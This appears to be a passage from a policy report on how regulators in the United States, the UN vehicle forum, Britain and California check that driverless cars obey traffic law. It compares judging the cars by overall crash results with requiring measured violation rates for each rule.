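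States write most traffic law and decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. NHTSA, the federal regulator, can act on a traffic violation when it points to a safety defect. It has interpreted this broadly enough to act on rolling stops and illegal passing of school buses without waiting for an injury. But it acts after cars have been breaking the rule in traffic, and it may not know how often they did so.

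Much of NHTSA's recent work has aimed to remove obstacles for manufacturers. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), another law firm's review, reports that the agency continued to pursue regulatory relief in the first half of 2026. In January it asked which safety standards no longer serve a useful purpose. According to NHTSA's *Report to Congress*, Congress has also pressed the agency to modernise its rules quickly so that the country does not lose its lead to foreign competitors.

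### The UN regulation: approval in advance

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle standards forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum put the same rules into two international agreements with different legal effects.

The 1958 agreement has 62 parties, and more than half of them took part in the vote. A vehicle approved under it in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it. They were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise one another's approvals. Having voted for the rules, the United States must consider them through its own procedures,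 but it may decide not to adopt them.

The rules were still a draft under the 1958 agreement in early December, although news reports had described them as adopted in June. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object.

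A manufacturer will have to run a safety management system, submit a safety case and monitor its vehicles after sale. The version of the rules for the 1998 agreement also requires simulated, track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these procedures than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense for software that has to handle a very wide range of situations, but it leaves much to each approval authority's judgement.

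Under the regulation, manufacturers must address traffic law before approval, and UN News reports that they must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules. Mutual recognition makes this harder, because an authority in one country may approve a car that will drive under another country's laws.

The rules also require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Britain proposed in May that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply that level, and should take national differences into account. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal, which would let manufacturers meet the requirement with quite different evidence. One could compare its car with a model driver, while another could describe how a careful driver behaves.

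### Britain: safe and legal driving

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving, and can be authorised, only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines driving legally as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Parliament thus accepted that an authorised car may sometimes break the law, and left the authorities to decide how much risk is acceptable.

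The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle. While the car drives itself, a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If the car commits an infraction, the authorities can investigate the company, order it to correct the problem and fine it.

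Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, with small trials of driverless passenger services from spring 2026. Britain has the clearest legal standard for obeying traffic rules but little experience of applying it. Regulators will probably need different limits for different rules, because a rate of one infraction per 10,000 miles might be acceptable for stopping slightly over a line but far too high for running a red light.

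### California's notices and targeted restrictions

California requires permits for driverless cars, and the rules it approved in April 2026 gave its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) more ways to respond to violations. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours.

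Unlike an ordinary ticket, a notice does not carry a fine. It gives the department a record of violations that did not cause a crash, which are mostly missing from federal crash reports. But a violation is recorded only if an officer is present. A city with more traffic patrols may issue more notices for the same driving, so the totals are a poor basis for comparing companies.

The department can also limit where a company's cars drive, how many it runs, how fast they go or in what weather, instead of suspending its whole permit. The order that took Waymo off the state's freeways in November is one such restriction. A regulator that can only suspend a whole permit may hesitate to act on a fault confined to one type of road, so the new power should make early action more likely.

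### Crash totals or proof for each rule

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state road safety offices, wants regulators to judge driverless cars mainly by their overall results. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Adkins called for data "collected over millions of miles" and warned against overreacting to a single viral video. This view's strength is that it puts preventing injuries first. If Waymo's estimate is right, its cars have about 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles than people do. If people drove 200 million miles in place of these cars while somebody proved that the cars keep every rule, there would be about 40 more serious crashes.

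Others ask for more than good average performance. For example, Gerdes wants the cars to obey traffic law, Rizaldi and Althoff wanted a proof that they do, and Austin's school district demanded a guarantee.

One video can be better evidence than Adkins allows, because cars with the same software tend to share its faults. NHTSA's school bus investigation began with a single news report. A fleet's average safety can also improve while one group becomes less safe. For example, a fleet might prevent hundreds of injuries at junctions but put children at greater risk beside a school bus.

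Those who favour overall results can reply that a strict rule sometimes makes driving more dangerous. They can also argue that nobody can prove a camera will recognise every stop arm, so requiring complete proof would keep every driverless car off the road.

It would be more practical to require a measured violation rate for each important rule, along with the number of times the rule applied. Britain could use these rates in its test of whether the risk is acceptably low, and they would reveal a faulty software release long before crash totals did. Neither the US federal crash reports nor California's police notices include how often each rule applied.
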